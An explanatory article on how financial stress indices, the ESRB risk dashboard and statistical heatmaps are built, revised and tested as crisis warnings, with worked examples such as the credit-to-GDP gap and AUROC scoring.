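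The next two versions dealt with the end of LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, which was meant to show what large banks charged each other for unsecured loans. Bejarano (2023) recounts in *The Transition to Alternative Reference Rates in the OFR Financial Stress Index* that regulators sought alternatives because of attempted manipulation and falling activity in the underlying market. In 2017 the British regulator announced that it would stop compelling banks to submit rates after 2021.

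*St. Louis Fed Financial Stress Index*, a page in ALFRED, the bank's archive of past data, dates version 3.0 of the index to 13 January 2022. That version replaced LIBOR in two yield spreads with the average over the previous 90 days of SOFR, the rate for borrowing overnight against US government debt. Version 4.0 followed on 10 November 2022 and used a forward-looking 90-day SOFR instead.

The choice between a backward-looking and a forward-looking rate matters when interest rates are changing quickly, as they were in 2022. Suppose the overnight rate climbs steadily from 1 to 4 per cent over 90 days. The backward-looking average is then 2.5 per cent, but a new three-month Treasury bill might yield 4 per cent or more. The spread between them would be −1.5 percentage points or lower, which would pull the index down although borrowing had not become easier. A forward-looking rate reflects what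 markets expect over the next three months, so it is comparable with the bill's yield.

SOFR also differs from LIBOR because its lenders hold government debt as security, so the rate contains very little compensation for the risk that a bank will default. When the OFR replaced seven obsolete inputs from 1 January 2022, Bejarano used the three-month commercial paper rate for two of the dollar measures. Commercial paper is unsecured short-term debt, in this case from highly rated financial companies, so its rate still reflects some of that default risk. When Bejarano calculated the index for 2020 to 2022 with the new inputs, it looked almost identical to the original.

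### How old readings change

A stress index's value for a past date can change even when the underlying market data stay the same. In another post on the FRED Blog, Michael McCracken and Joseph McGillicuddy compared ten editions of the original St. Louis index, one from each year between 2010 and 2019. Stress in 1996 was below normal in the March 2010 edition but above normal in more recent ones.

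This is the event reclassification problem that led Holló and colleagues to use ranks, but here new data made an old reading look worse instead of milder. Suppose an interest rate was 5 per cent in 1996 and its average up to 2010 was 5.2 per cent, so the 1996 reading was slightly below average. If nine years of very low rates then reduce the average to 3.5 per cent, the same reading becomes high. In a principal component index, the weights change too, because new data alter the correlations.

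The Chicago index changes for more reasons, because some of its monthly and quarterly inputs arrive late or are themselves revised. The Chicago Fed describes the changes as usually very small, but they can alter the recent trend. On 22 January 2026, FRED's *Chicago Fed National Financial Conditions Index (NFCI)* showed conditions loosening steadily, from −0.561 on 2 January to −0.590 on 16 January. By 4 February, FRED showed −0.550 and −0.560 for the same dates, which reduced the apparent loosening by about two-thirds.

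The Kansas City Fed also recalculates its index's whole history each month. In September 2021 it had to replace one of the inputs, an index of bank shares, with another that didn't go back far enough. According to FRED's *Kansas City Financial Stress Index*, the bank used linear regression to estimate the missing values from 1989 to 2004.

The OFR calculates each day's value from the data available that day and does not revise it later. When it replaced the LIBOR-based inputs, it kept using the old series to help determine the weights, but only their observations from before the change. This let the OFR include replacements with very little history. For two of them, its data started on 24 November 2021, although Monin's original rule required at least 500 trading days of data.

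The OFR's record shows what a user could have known at the time, so a researcher can test the index without hindsight. But a reading of 2 in 2003 and a reading of 2 in 2018 are measured from different averages, with different weights. The regional banks measure every week on the same scale, which makes crises easier to compare, but today's figure for September 2008 is not one that anyone saw that month.

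### The index that Cleveland withdrew

The Cleveland Fed built its index for supervisors. In 2012 its economists suggested that readings above certain thresholds could prompt closer monitoring, more reporting by banks or higher capital requirements. They divided the scale into four grades and estimated that a reading in the top grade, above 1.68, meant a 53.3 per cent probability of a systemic stress episode.

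The Cleveland Fed's 2012 index had 11 components from four types of market. By September 2013, the Cleveland Fed (2013) had expanded it to 16 components from six types of market. HousingWire reported that the two additions were real estate and securitisation, the packaging of loans into tradable securities. Tim Bianco, a Cleveland Fed economist, said securitisation had recently been contributing the most to overall stress.

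In May 2016 the Cleveland Fed discovered errors in the calculations for its financial stress index. According to an advisory now at the top of the bank's *The Cleveland Financial Stress Index* (2012), the errors caused the index to overestimate stress in the real estate and securitisation markets, and the bank discontinued it that year. The St. Louis Fed, which distributed the data, first posted a notice that the index was temporarily unavailable. According to FRED's *Cleveland Financial Stress Index*, the Cleveland Fed then promised a revised version for the fourth quarter of 2016, but decided after its review to end the index.

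The Cleveland index's last reading, on 5 May 2016, was 1.47, which the bank classed as moderate stress. The St. Louis index was below zero at the time. Comparing the two would have shown that they disagreed, but not that both had faults. Cleveland's calculations exaggerated stress. The original St. Louis index missed some stress because trends in interest rates and share prices distorted it.

### How closely the indices agree

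*Disentangling diverse measures* found high correlations between stress indices, though not as high as one might expect. In *Financial Conditions Indexes*, Reinbold and Restrepo-Echavarria (2017) reported a correlation of 0.95 between two US indices, Kansas City and Chicago. The St. Louis index had a correlation of 0.73 with Kansas City and 0.72 with Chicago, so it shared only about half of its variance with either. They used the original St. Louis index, and the problem that version 2.0 corrected may partly explain these lower correlations.

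The Kansas City and Chicago Feds both derive their index weights from common movement in the data, and they use many of the same kinds of spread. But the weighting method can't explain much of the agreement between their indices, because Bloomberg's index, a plain average, had a correlation of 0.89 with Kansas City's and 0.87 with Chicago's. The VIX alone had a correlation of 0.86 with Kansas City's index, which is high for a single public series, even one that is among the index's 11 inputs. Reinbold and Restrepo-Echavarria advise users to look at several indices.

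In late March 2026 the three regional banks' indices all showed below-average stress, but they had moved in different directions over the month. The St. Louis index rose from −0.44 on 27 February to −0.18 on 27 March. FRED showed the Chicago index at −0.44 for 27 March, slightly higher than at the start of the month. Kansas City's monthly index edged down from −0.57 in February to −0.59 in March, according to ALFRED's *Kansas City Financial Stress Index (KCFSI)*. The Chicago index had fallen to −0.51 by 22 May 2026, according to a later reading on FRED.

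### Whether complex weights beat a plain average

*The simpler the better* (Arrigoni, Bobasu and Venditti, 2020) compared simple averages with a factor model whose weights change over time, using monthly data for 18 economies from January 1995 to May 2020. One of the averages put half its weight on spreads and share volatility and split the rest roughly equally among interest rates, exchange rates, share returns and house prices. This average gave the strongest signal of severe falls in industrial production and was most closely related to later banking crises. The factor model was not the best in any of the four tests.

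They give three reasons. First, principal components and factor models work best when the series move closely together, but among the nine indicators they examined, only 3 of the 36 correlations exceeded 0.3 in absolute value. An index built from such data mostly follows a few related series. The Chicago index, for example, closely tracks credit spreads and hardly reflects lending standards. Second, the analyst has little control over whether a series raises or lowers the index. When a country borrows in dollars, a fall in its currency makes that debt more expensive, so the fall should usually count as tighter conditions, but a statistical method may give it the opposite sign. Third, the weights reflect past crises, so a market that has never caused one may get almost no weight.

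The 2020 average depended on a judgement about which indicators deserved half the weight. A later version, summarised in *Financial conditions around the World* (2024), gives every indicator the same weight. This average ranked first in 10 of 19 cases at predicting the risk of falls in industrial production from data available at the time. It also predicted banking crises significantly better than either complex method, but the differences for currency crises weren't statistically significant.

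This is good evidence about weights, because all three methods used the same inputs. Arrigoni and colleagues also found that their simple indices outperformed the CISS and the Chicago index, but that advantage could come from the inputs, since their indices include house prices and household credit, which the CISS leaves out. Chavleishvili and Kremer found instead that the CISS consistently beats alternative indicators at forecasting the worst outcomes for growth. Each team found that its own index did best. Still, they agree more than this suggests, since the daily CISS gives all its indicators equal weight and then accounts for the changing correlations between them.

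There may be too few crises to show which way of building an index works best. In *Assessing and Combining Financial Conditions Indexes*, Aramonte, Rosen and Schindler (2013) tested how well such indices predict share returns and economic data over short horizons. The indices predicted reliably only when the sample included the 2008 crisis. They attribute this partly to designers tailoring their indices to that crisis, and partly to securities trading at different times, so that some prices respond late to news already in the index. A plain average avoids weights fitted to 2008, which is a reason to prefer it even when it predicts no better, but its designers still chose the inputs knowing which markets had failed.

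## How risk dashboards and heatmaps present many indicators

The designers of a risk dashboard choose its indicators but do not have to estimate weights for them, and readers have to work out what the indicators mean together. The ESRB's dashboard, for example, keeps far more information than an index does but leaves most of the interpretation to its readers. Many heatmaps average their indicators before colouring them, which makes them closer to an index than their resemblance to dashboards suggests.

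### What the ESRB's dashboard contains

The ESRB (2026) produced the latest issue of its dashboard on 12 June 2026. The issue has 71 numbered indicators in eight categories. Several indicators need more than one chart, so the issue has 90 charts over 47 pages. Neither the dashboard as a whole nor any category has a score.

| Category | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Interlinkages and composite measures | 10 | The CISS; banks' lending by type of borrower |
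| Macro risk | 11 | Credit-to-GDP gap; unemployment |
| Credit risk | 14 | Loan growth; over- or undervaluation of homes |
| Funding and liquidity | 9 | Spread on loans between banks; loan-to-deposit ratio |
| Market risk | 6 | Price/earnings ratios; exchange rate volatility |
| Profitability and solvency | 5 | Banks' return on equity; insurers' solvency ratio |
| Structural risk | 7 | Size of the banking sector relative to GDP |
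| Central counterparties | 9 | Resources set aside for a member's default |

Central counterparties are firms that stand between the buyer and the seller of a trade and guarantee it to both.

The ESRB chooses not to combine the dashboard's 71 entries into a single number, but some of the entries are themselves composites. Chart 1.1 is the CISS, the best-known European stress index. When it rises, readers can use the other charts to find out which banks or countries are exposed. Chart 1.2 shows the estimated probability that at least two of 15 large banks will default within a year. The estimate comes from the prices of credit default swaps, contracts that insure against default, so in practice it measures how fragile investors think the system is. The indicator for overvalued homes combines four valuation methods, from a simple price-to-rent ratio to a statistical model of housing demand.

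In its indicator notes, the ESRB gives three principles for choosing the dashboard's indicators: relevance to macroprudential policy, availability of data and, where possible, a forward-looking character. The second principle means that a risk can't have a chart if nobody collects figures on it, however relevant it is.

The data vary in quality and come from the ECB, the European Commission, the EU's banking and insurance authorities and commercial suppliers such as Bloomberg and Moody's. For central counterparties, the ESRB relies on figures that the firms themselves publish. It has not verified them, and its secretariat warns that it can't rule out errors. The section on central counterparties covers 20 firms, including seven from outside the EU, because some foreign ones also serve many European clients.

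The ESRB last reviewed the composition and presentation of the whole dashboard in the fourth quarter of 2019. It has made smaller changes since then. In 2020, for example, it replaced a measure of how much risk insurers keep with one of how much they pass on to reinsurers. According to the methodological annex of the ESRB (2026), most series no longer include the United Kingdom following Brexit, but the series for the probability of company defaults still does.

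A chart can also hide how badly the weakest institutions are doing. For banks' profitability, the ESRB shows the median bank and the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the sample. About 48 of the 194 banks therefore lie below the range at any time, and the chart would look much the same whether one of them was close to failure or merely unprofitable. The data behind the charts also differ in age. The CISS relies on market prices that are days old, whereas the figures on how long insurers' assets and liabilities run use only fourth-quarter data, so in June the newest reading is from the previous December.

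### What the disclaimer rules out

In a disclaimer on the cover of the June issue, the ESRB describes the dashboard as "not an early-warning system" and tells users not to base "any mechanical form of inference" on the indicators.

A mechanical inference would be a rule such as "if loan growth exceeds 10 per cent, a crisis is likely". The Cleveland Fed attached this kind of rule to its stress index when it matched each grade of the index to a probability of systemic stress. The ESRB doesn't publish such thresholds for its dashboard. Two of its charts have a reference line, at 60 per cent of GDP for government debt and 3 per cent for the budget deficit, but these are the limits in the EU's budget rules, and a country that crosses one is not necessarily closer to a financial crisis.

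The indicator notes contain good reasons for caution, though the ESRB doesn't present them as a defence of the disclaimer. Many of the indicators can point to trouble whether they are high or low, so a rule with a single threshold would miss one of the two problems. Fast loan growth may mean that banks are lending to people who can't repay, while slow loan growth may mean that banks are too weak to support an expansion. Thin lending margins encourage excessive borrowing and cast doubt on banks' business models, but wide margins can cut smaller companies off from credit.

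Other indicators matter mainly in combination. The ESRB says a country with overvalued homes and heavily indebted households may be heading for a credit bubble, and a systemic crisis could follow if banks don't have enough capital to absorb the losses. Its dashboard lists house valuations under credit risk, household debt under macro risk, and bank capital under profitability and solvency. An analyst who reads across the three categories can spot the pattern, but the average for each category might look moderate.

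The disclaimer seems to conflict with the ESRB's note that the credit-to-GDP gap offers "an early warning signal" of a possible credit bubble. The two statements may be compatible, since the disclaimer covers the whole set of indicators and the note describes only one. But the ESRB also adds several caveats about the gap, which are easier to understand once you know how it is calculated.

### The credit-to-GDP gap, step by step

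The gap is the ratio of credit to GDP minus its long-run trend, in percentage points. Credit means total credit to households and non-financial companies from all lenders, not only domestic banks, wherever the Bank for International Settlements has the data. GDP is the sum of the last four quarters. The trend is difficult to determine because it cannot be observed.

The ESRB estimates it with a Hodrick-Prescott filter, a standard method for separating a slow trend from the fluctuations around it. If yₜ is the ratio in quarter t and τₜ is the trend, the filter picks the trend values that minimise

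Σ (yₜ − τₜ)² + λ Σ [(τₜ₊₁ − τₜ) − (τₜ − τₜ₋₁)]²

The first sum grows as the trend moves further from the data, and the second grows as the slope of the trend changes more from one quarter to the next. The smoothing parameter λ (lambda) sets the weight of the second sum relative to the first. If λ were zero, the trend would follow the data exactly and the gap would always be zero, while a very large λ would make the trend a straight line.

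Economists who study business cycles usually set λ to 1,600 for quarterly data. The ESRB uses 400,000, which suits much longer cycles. The appropriate value grows with the fourth power of the cycle's length, so a credit cycle four times as long as a business cycle would need a λ of 1,600 × 4⁴, or 409,600.

The filter is also one-sided. For each quarter, the ESRB runs the calculation on the data up to that quarter and keeps only the last point of the trend. A two-sided filter would also use later data and give a better estimate of the trend, but nobody could have calculated that estimate at the time.

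Suppose credit stays at 100 per cent of GDP for ten years and then rises by two points a quarter for two years, to 116 per cent. With λ at 400,000, the one-sided trend ends between 105 and 106, so the gap is a little over 10 points. The indicator is meant to detect this kind of large departure from credit's own past.

Now suppose credit stays at 116 per cent for another ten years. The filter fits an upward trend through the earlier low period and the high one that followed. By the end, the trend is just below 120 and the gap is between −3 and −4 points. Households and companies owe as much relative to GDP as they did at the end of the boom, but a reader who had only the gap would conclude that credit was unusually scarce. The gap measures how far debt is from its trend, and high debt raises the trend if it lasts long enough. This is a good argument for the dashboard format, because the ESRB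 also shows household and company debt in separate charts, where the high level would still be visible.

Besides the false rise in a recession, the ESRB warns that the gap may be uninformative in countries where the financial sector is still catching up or where the data contain a break. In the Czech Republic and Slovakia, banks cleared bad loans from their books after a crisis in the late 1990s, which distorted the gap for years. The ESRB expected the same in some euro area countries after their more recent crises. It also states that the dashboard's version of the gap has no direct link to the countercyclical capital buffer.

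### A severe risk without a chart

The ESRB released the June issue, its 56th, on 2 July 2026, along with the conclusions of its General Board's meeting a week earlier. The ESRB's *Outcomes of the 62nd General Board meeting* (2026) reports that the board thought macro-financial risks had eased but cyber risk had become severe. The board singled out frontier AI models, the most capable available, and called their abilities a structural increase in systemic cyber risk to the EU's financial system.

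None of the 71 indicators in the issue measures cyber risk, the one risk that the board said had become severe. The issue has no chart of attacks, service outages or the number of banks that depend on the same software supplier.

The principle of data availability may be part of the explanation, though some figures do exist. Cyprus Mail's *Banks face growing cyber risks as AI and financial links raise concerns* (2026) quotes Christodoulos Patsalides, governor of the Central Bank of Cyprus, who counted about 800 publicly disclosed cyberattacks worldwide in 2025 that had a political dimension or targeted critical infrastructure, twice as many as in 2022. The euro area had nearly 200, six times as many as in 2022. Patsalides complained that conventional economic indicators don't capture this growth.

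A chart of these counts would be hard to interpret. A rise may only mean that victims have become more willing to disclose attacks, and the count treats a defaced website and a disabled payment system as one attack each. Cyprus Mail reports that the European Banking Authority is worried about a different problem, that trouble at one technology provider could spread to all the banks that share it. To measure that risk, supervisors would need to know which banks depend on which providers, and attack counts don't include that information.

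The General Board's concern grew over the following months. According to newmoney's *ESRB*, a Greek press report, the board met on 26 November, named cyber risk as the most important systemic threat to the EU's financial system, and raised its assessment of risk from government debt. zougla.gr's *Στο «κόκκινο» οι κυβερνοεπιθέσεις, η «φούσκα» της AI και το δημόσιο χρέος* adds that the board lowered its assessments of macroeconomic and credit risk at the same meeting, citing the strong labour market, corporate profits and well-capitalised banks and insurers. The board could move these four assessments in different directions because it keeps them separate, whereas in a single score the changes would have partly cancelled out.

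### Judgement alongside the indicators

The General Board's ratings are separate from the dashboard. In its annual report for 2025, the ESRB listed risks as of March 2026 and gave each a colour, over a three-year horizon. It rated a sharp and disorderly fall in markets, possibly amplified by investment funds and other non-banks, as severe. The list can also include a hybrid attack or a prolonged war, because a committee can rate a risk without having a time series for it.

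The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's supervisor for securities markets, colour-codes risks in a similar way. The opening table of the *TRV Risk Monitor* (2026) covers six categories of risk, including operational and environmental risk, and four parts of the market. A colour shows the current level of each, and arrows show the change since the last assessment and the outlook for the next quarter. ESMA calls its assessment of what drives these risks "narrative-based", meaning that people weigh the evidence and argue for a rating instead of using a formula to turn numbers into colours.

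The two institutions use the same colours with different meanings.

| Colour | ESRB | ESMA |
|---|---|---|
| **Green** | Not in the key | Potential risk |
| **Yellow** | Systemic risk | Elevated risk |
| **Orange** | Elevated systemic risk | High risk |
| **Red** | Severe systemic risk | Very high risk |

The ESRB shows "elevated" in orange and ESMA shows it in yellow, so a reader comparing the colours in their two tables could see a disagreement where there is none.

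Judgement fills gaps in the data, but outsiders can't check it the way they can recalculate the credit-to-GDP gap. If ESMA moves a risk from orange to red, outsiders can't tell whether the evidence changed or the people assessing it did, which makes ratings harder to compare across years.

The ESRB reports that in June 2025, following a review by a high-level group, its General Board agreed to move towards a more holistic assessment of risks. This would cover activities that matter for stability, such as securitisation or central clearing, as well as types of firm. The board also wants its regular assessments to include its analysis of the macroprudential stance, which compares the risks in a country with the resilience and policy measures already in place. One tool for this analysis is a growth-at-risk model, which estimates how badly the economy could do in unfavourable conditions.

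The most ambitious part is a stress test for the entire financial system, built on a model from the ECB. A stress test calculates the losses from an assumed bad scenario, and this one is meant to apply the same scenario to several sectors and follow the effects from one to another. For example, a fire sale of government bonds by hedge funds would also cause losses at banks and insurers. A dashboard can show the funds' leverage and the banks' bond holdings in separate charts, but estimating those further losses takes a tool like the stress test, with the right connections in its model. The ESRB was still developing the tool when it published the report.

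### How a heatmap turns numbers into colours

ESMA's table has the appearance of a heatmap, but its colours come from discussion. In a statistical heatmap, a rule assigns them. The designs vary, but the work usually has four steps:

1. Choose a reference for each indicator, such as its historical average, its past range, its trend or a fixed limit.
2. Convert the distance from the reference into a score on a common scale.
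3. Average the scores of related indicators to get one for the group.
4. Divide the scale into bands and give each band a colour.

The colour of a cell can depend on the reference chosen in the first step. In the earlier example, the country's credit has stayed at 116 per cent of GDP for ten years after a boom. The cell is red if the reference is the whole past range, because credit is at its highest level on record, but green if the reference is the trend, because credit is below it. Both colours are correct, but a reader who sees only the cell doesn't know which reference was used.

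Designers also have to decide whether high or low values of each indicator are bad. Low bank capital is worrying, so its score has to be reversed. Loan growth and lending margins can signal trouble at either extreme, but a one-directional score treats one extreme as safe. For example, a heatmap of vulnerabilities normally colours fast loan growth red and slow loan growth green because it is meant to detect a boom, so the loan growth cell would be green during a credit crunch.

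### One series, two colours

The choice of scale can matter as much as the choice of reference. Suppose loans to households grew at the following annual rates over ten years, in per cent:

3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 15, 6

The last figure is the current one. The 15 is from a boom the year before.

One common rule scores an indicator by the share of observations in its history that are no higher than the current value. For example, if the current value is 6 and nine of ten observations are no higher than 6, the score is 0.9. On a heatmap where scores are green up to 0.4, yellow up to 0.6, orange up to 0.8 and red above that, the indicator's cell is red.

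Another common rule measures how many standard deviations the current value is from the average. The average is 5.4 and the standard deviation is about 3.3, so the current value is 0.2 standard deviations above average. If the thresholds are 0.5 for yellow, 1 for orange and 2 for red, the cell is green.

| | Score | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| **Rank in its history** | 0.9 | Red |
| **Distance from the average** | 0.2 standard deviations | Green |
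| **Distance from the average, without the boom year** | 1.8 standard deviations | Orange |

The rules disagree because of the boom, which raises the average and more than triples the standard deviation, making growth of 6 per cent look ordinary. Without that year, the second rule gives orange. The boom barely changes the rank, because a 15 counts as just one more value above 6.

Which rule is better depends on what the user is worried about. Someone who thinks only growth like that of the boom year is dangerous will be content with green, while someone who wants to know whether lending is faster than in almost every normal year will prefer the rank. A supervisor might sensibly refuse to take either colour as evidence without the numbers beneath it, which is also the practical reason to publish the series together with the grid.

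Dashboard designers also have to choose where each colour band begins. If red marks the top fifth of past values, a stationary indicator will be red about a fifth of the time over a long period, whatever the real level of danger. A dashboard with 71 such indicators would show about 14 red cells on average, so users have to look for an unusual number or pattern of them.

### The weights inside a heatmap

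Averaging indicators within a group can hide extreme values, which dashboards were supposed to avoid. Suppose a row for household debt has four indicators with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.15 and 0.10. Their average is 0.525, which is yellow under the rank rule above. Two of the indicators are close to their record highs, but the row is the same yellow it would be if all four scored 0.525 and none were unusually high.

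A designer could colour the row by its worst indicator instead. That would catch the two high scores, but the row would usually be red. If ten independent indicators are each red for the top fifth of their readings, at least one will be red 89 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Real indicators tend to move together, which lowers the figure, but any large group will still have the problem.

In a plain average, a group's weight depends on how many indicators it has. Suppose a row for property contains six housing indicators, each scoring 0.4, and two commercial property indicators, each scoring 0.9. The plain average of all eight is 0.525, again yellow. If the designer averages each group separately and then averages the two results, the score is 0.65, which is orange. Housing has three-quarters of the weight in the plain average because statisticians publish more series about homes than about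 offices.

The designer of a heatmap can give housing three times the weight of commercial property without stating any weights, whereas Holló and colleagues had to state a weight for each segment of the CISS. To work out a heatmap's weights, a user has to count the indicators in each group and find out the order in which the designer averaged them.

Unlike an index, a heatmap with ten or twelve rows usually averages indicators only within each row, so a weak spot in one row can't cancel out strength in another. Where the individual indicators are also available, a user can trace a row's colour back to them. Users can do something similar with the CISS when the ESRB splits it into contributions from each market segment, so the two kinds of tool differ in degree.

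### Heatmaps in use

Federal Reserve staff built one of the most influential designs, described in *Mapping Heat in the U.S. Financial System* (Aikman, Kiley and colleagues, 2015). They sorted 44 indicators into three categories: valuation pressures, borrowing by households and businesses, and the health of the financial sector. They standardised the series, averaged them into narrower components, and showed where each component stood relative to its own history. They presented this algorithm as a complement to the judgement that most official institutions rely on.

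They also calculated summary measures for the system as a whole, so their heatmap is a composite index with its intermediate stages left visible. A reader who doubts the total can check the category, the component or the original series.

Norges Bank's heatmap has a similar design. Arbatli and Johansen grouped its 39 indicators into three areas: risk appetite and asset valuations, the vulnerabilities of households and businesses, and those of the financial sector. The heatmap consists of ribbons, horizontal strips that run from past to present and are coloured from green for low vulnerability to red for high. The composite ribbons are averages of individual indicators. A reader can compare a ribbon's colour today with its colour before the Norwegian banking crisis of around 1990 or before 2008. This comparison is more useful than one with a fixed threshold, but it assumes that the next crisis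 will build up in a similar way.

The US Treasury's OFR launched its Financial System Vulnerabilities Monitor in 2017. It was a heatmap of 58 indicators in six categories: macroeconomic, market, credit, solvency and leverage, funding and liquidity, and contagion. The OFR kept it separate from its stress index, so that the monitor tracked vulnerabilities and the index tracked current stress. The monitor's categories overlap heavily with those of the ESRB's dashboard, which is not colour-coded and includes a section on central counterparties that the monitor lacked.

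The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) scores the risks of a single industry, insurance. It converts its indicators into scores, combines them within each category of risk and rates each category from low to very high, with an arrow for the recent trend. For its category of digitalisation and cyber risk, EIOPA relies partly on the assessments of national supervisors. The ESRB could also use supervisors' assessments to cover this risk. They would be softer evidence than an interest rate spread, but a chart of them would at least have brought the subject to readers' attention in June 2026.

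The Federal Reserve's own *Financial Stability Report* does without a total score. It groups vulnerabilities under four headings:

- **Asset valuations.** When prices are high relative to earnings, rents or past norms, they have further to fall.
- **Borrowing by businesses and households.** Heavily indebted borrowers have to cut spending or default when their incomes drop.
- **Leverage in the financial sector.** Banks and funds with little capital of their own can absorb fewer losses before they have to sell assets or stop lending.
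- **Funding risks.** Institutions that finance themselves with money that investors can withdraw at short notice are exposed to runs.

These headings closely match Aikman and colleagues' three categories, except that the Fed divides the financial sector into leverage and funding. This is useful because the two can move separately. A bank may have plenty of capital and still fail if its depositors all withdraw their money in the same week, yet averaging its leverage and funding scores would give it a middling result.

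## Which tools warn before a crisis and which register it

Measures of vulnerability have tended to rise years before a financial crisis, while stress indices have usually stayed low until it began. Stress indices can still give a few months' warning of the economic damage that follows. This evidence comes from very few crises, and how well a tool performs depends on which event it is meant to predict.

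### How to score a warning

To test an indicator as an alarm, researchers choose an event to predict, such as a banking crisis that starts within the next three years. They then choose a threshold, and any reading at or above it counts as a signal. The hit rate is the share of pre-crisis periods that had a signal. The false alarm rate is the share of normal periods that had one.

Suppose an indicator's yearly readings over ten years were the numbers from 1 to 10, in some order. The three years shortly before a crisis had readings of 10, 8 and 5, and the other seven years were normal.

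| Threshold | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 of 3 (33%) | 0 of 7 (0%) |
| 8 | 2 of 3 (67%) | 1 of 7 (14%) |
| 5 | 3 of 3 (100%) | 3 of 7 (43%) |
| 1 | 3 of 3 (100%) | 7 of 7 (100%) |

A lower threshold catches more crises but also raises more false alarms. Plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve, or AUROC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen pre-crisis year has a higher reading than a randomly chosen normal year. The example has 21 pairs of one pre-crisis year and one normal year, and the pre-crisis reading is higher in 17, so the AUROC is 0.81. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect indicator 1.

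The AUROC does not reflect how rare crises are. In a country where 5 years out of 100 come shortly before a crisis, a threshold with a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false alarm rate of 20 per cent would produce 4 hits and 19 false alarms. Only 4 of the 23 signals (17 per cent) would be right. A supervisor might still act on such a signal if precautions do little harm compared with a crisis, but it would be wrong to announce that a crisis was likely.

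The choice of event to test against can matter even more than the choice of indicator. Suppose a stress index has annual readings of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 9, 8 and 6, and a crisis occupies the sixth and seventh years. If the event is "a crisis is under way", the AUROC is 1, the best possible score, because 9 and 8 are higher than every other reading. If the event is "a crisis will begin within two years", the index should be high in the fourth and fifth years, but it reads 2 and 1. Tests of this kind usually leave out the crisis years, and all the other readings are higher than these two, so the AUROC is 0, the worst possible score.

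### What stress indices showed in 2007 and 2008

The historical data closely resemble that example. Chavleishvili and Kremer found very low stress across market segments in the American data for 31 January 2007. Danielsson reports that the euro area CISS stood at 0.0818 in June 2007, and Money and Banking notes that measured stress was at one of its lowest points in early 2007.

According to Holló and colleagues, the CISS first reached an extreme level in August 2007, when BNP Paribas suspended its funds, and peaked again when the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008. Its largest jump came in September 2008, with the failure of Lehman Brothers and the rescue of the insurer AIG. It reached its maximum in November, when the US government abandoned its plan to buy banks' bad assets. Stress then declined steadily until mid-April 2010, when investors began to doubt the debts of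 euro area governments. The original St. Louis index followed a similar path, rising after September 2007 and reaching its maximum in September 2008, according to *Measuring Systemic Risk* (2022).

So the CISS gave no warning of August 2007, but it was already at extreme levels 13 months before Lehman failed. Whether that counts as a warning again depends on which event it is scored against. Users at the time could not have known this episode would get worse, because earlier spikes had often faded. Stress subsided quickly after the stock market crash of October 1987 and after Britain and Italy left the European Exchange Rate Mechanism in September 1992.

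Holló and colleagues could match every extreme peak in the CISS to a known event, which suggests few false alarms. They found it harder to rule out missed crises. The possible misses were the 1994 bond market slump, the 1994 Mexican peso crisis and the 1997 Asian crisis, none of which raised the CISS much. They argue that these caused only isolated tension in the euro area, and cite research on contagion that broadly agrees. This outside support is important because without it, anyone could excuse a missed crisis by declaring that it had not been systemic.

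### The level at which stress starts to hurt

Holló and colleagues also estimated how high the CISS has to be before it harms the economy. They used a threshold vector autoregression, which has one set of coefficients for calm periods and another for stressful ones. The variables were the CISS and the annual growth of industrial production in the euro area, in monthly data from January 1987 to June 2011. A month belongs to the high-stress regime if

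CISSₜ₋₂ ≥ τ

where CISSₜ₋₂ is the index two months earlier and τ (tau) is the threshold. They ran the model with many values of τ and kept the one that fitted the data best, which was 0.3233.

Below the threshold, an increase in stress has no significant effect on output, and neither variable helps to predict the other. Above it, a typical shock of 0.06 to the index leaves annual output about 2.7 per cent lower after four months, and the effects take about a year to fade. A fall in output also raises financial stress above the threshold, so the two can reinforce each other.

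The 2.7 per cent is best treated as an upper bound, as Holló and colleagues suggest. Their model assumes that stress can affect output within the same month but that output can't affect stress that quickly, so some of the damage it attributes to finance may have started elsewhere. The broad result held when they reversed this assumption.

The threshold is less exact than its four decimal places suggest. With a delay of one month instead of two, the estimate was 0.2960, and a simpler test based on a single equation gave 0.2957 and 0.2747. These differences matter in borderline cases. Danielsson reports that after the United Kingdom voted to leave the EU in June 2016, the index rose from 0.1844 to 0.3198 within a week, which is above these three estimates but below the preferred one. Because the model uses monthly averages, one week at that level would not be enough to show that the index had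 crossed the threshold.

### Stress indices as forecasts of bad growth

More recent tests use growth-at-risk, which the euro area's rescue fund, the ESM (2026), describes as the lower end of the range of possible GDP growth, given current conditions. It is typically the 5 or 10 per cent quantile of the forecast distribution. If the 5 per cent quantile for next year is −2 per cent, there is a one in twenty chance, according to the model, that growth will be −2 per cent or lower.

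Researchers score such a forecast with an asymmetric penalty. For a quantile γ (gamma), a forecast q and an outcome y, the penalty is

- γ × (y − q) if growth turns out above the forecast;
- (1 − γ) × (q − y) if it turns out below.

With γ at 0.05 and a forecast of −2 per cent, the penalty is 0.05 × 3, or 0.15, if growth is 1 per cent, and 0.95 × 3, or 2.85, if growth is −5 per cent. The average penalty is lowest for a model that estimates the quantile correctly, because always predicting disaster leads to many small penalties and never predicting it leads to a few very large ones.

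Chavleishvili, Engle and colleagues (2021), in *The risk management approach to macro-prudential policy*, applied quantile methods to euro area data from the third quarter of 1988 to the end of 2018. A shock to the CISS made the worst growth outcomes worse but hardly changed the median or the best outcomes. When they left the CISS out of the model, the estimated downside risk for 2008–09 appeared much later and was smaller, and the model missed almost all of the downside risk in the sovereign debt crisis of 2010–12. They found similar results for the United States using data from 1973 onward.

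The quantile regressions in which the daily CISS beat its rivals come from Chavleishvili and Kremer's 2025 article. They also used the index for nowcasting, or estimating the present state of the economy before official figures arrive. Because GDP is quarterly and the CISS is daily, they used a method that can mix data of different frequencies. The index helped nowcast downside risk even in periods they had not used to fit the model.

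Kremer helped to design the CISS and is an author of both papers, so tests by others are stronger evidence. In *Vulnerable growth in the Euro Area*, Figueres and Jarociński found that the CISS was more informative about the worst growth outcomes than measures of single market segments or a principal component of those measures. The ECB published their paper in its own series, so the test is only partly independent.

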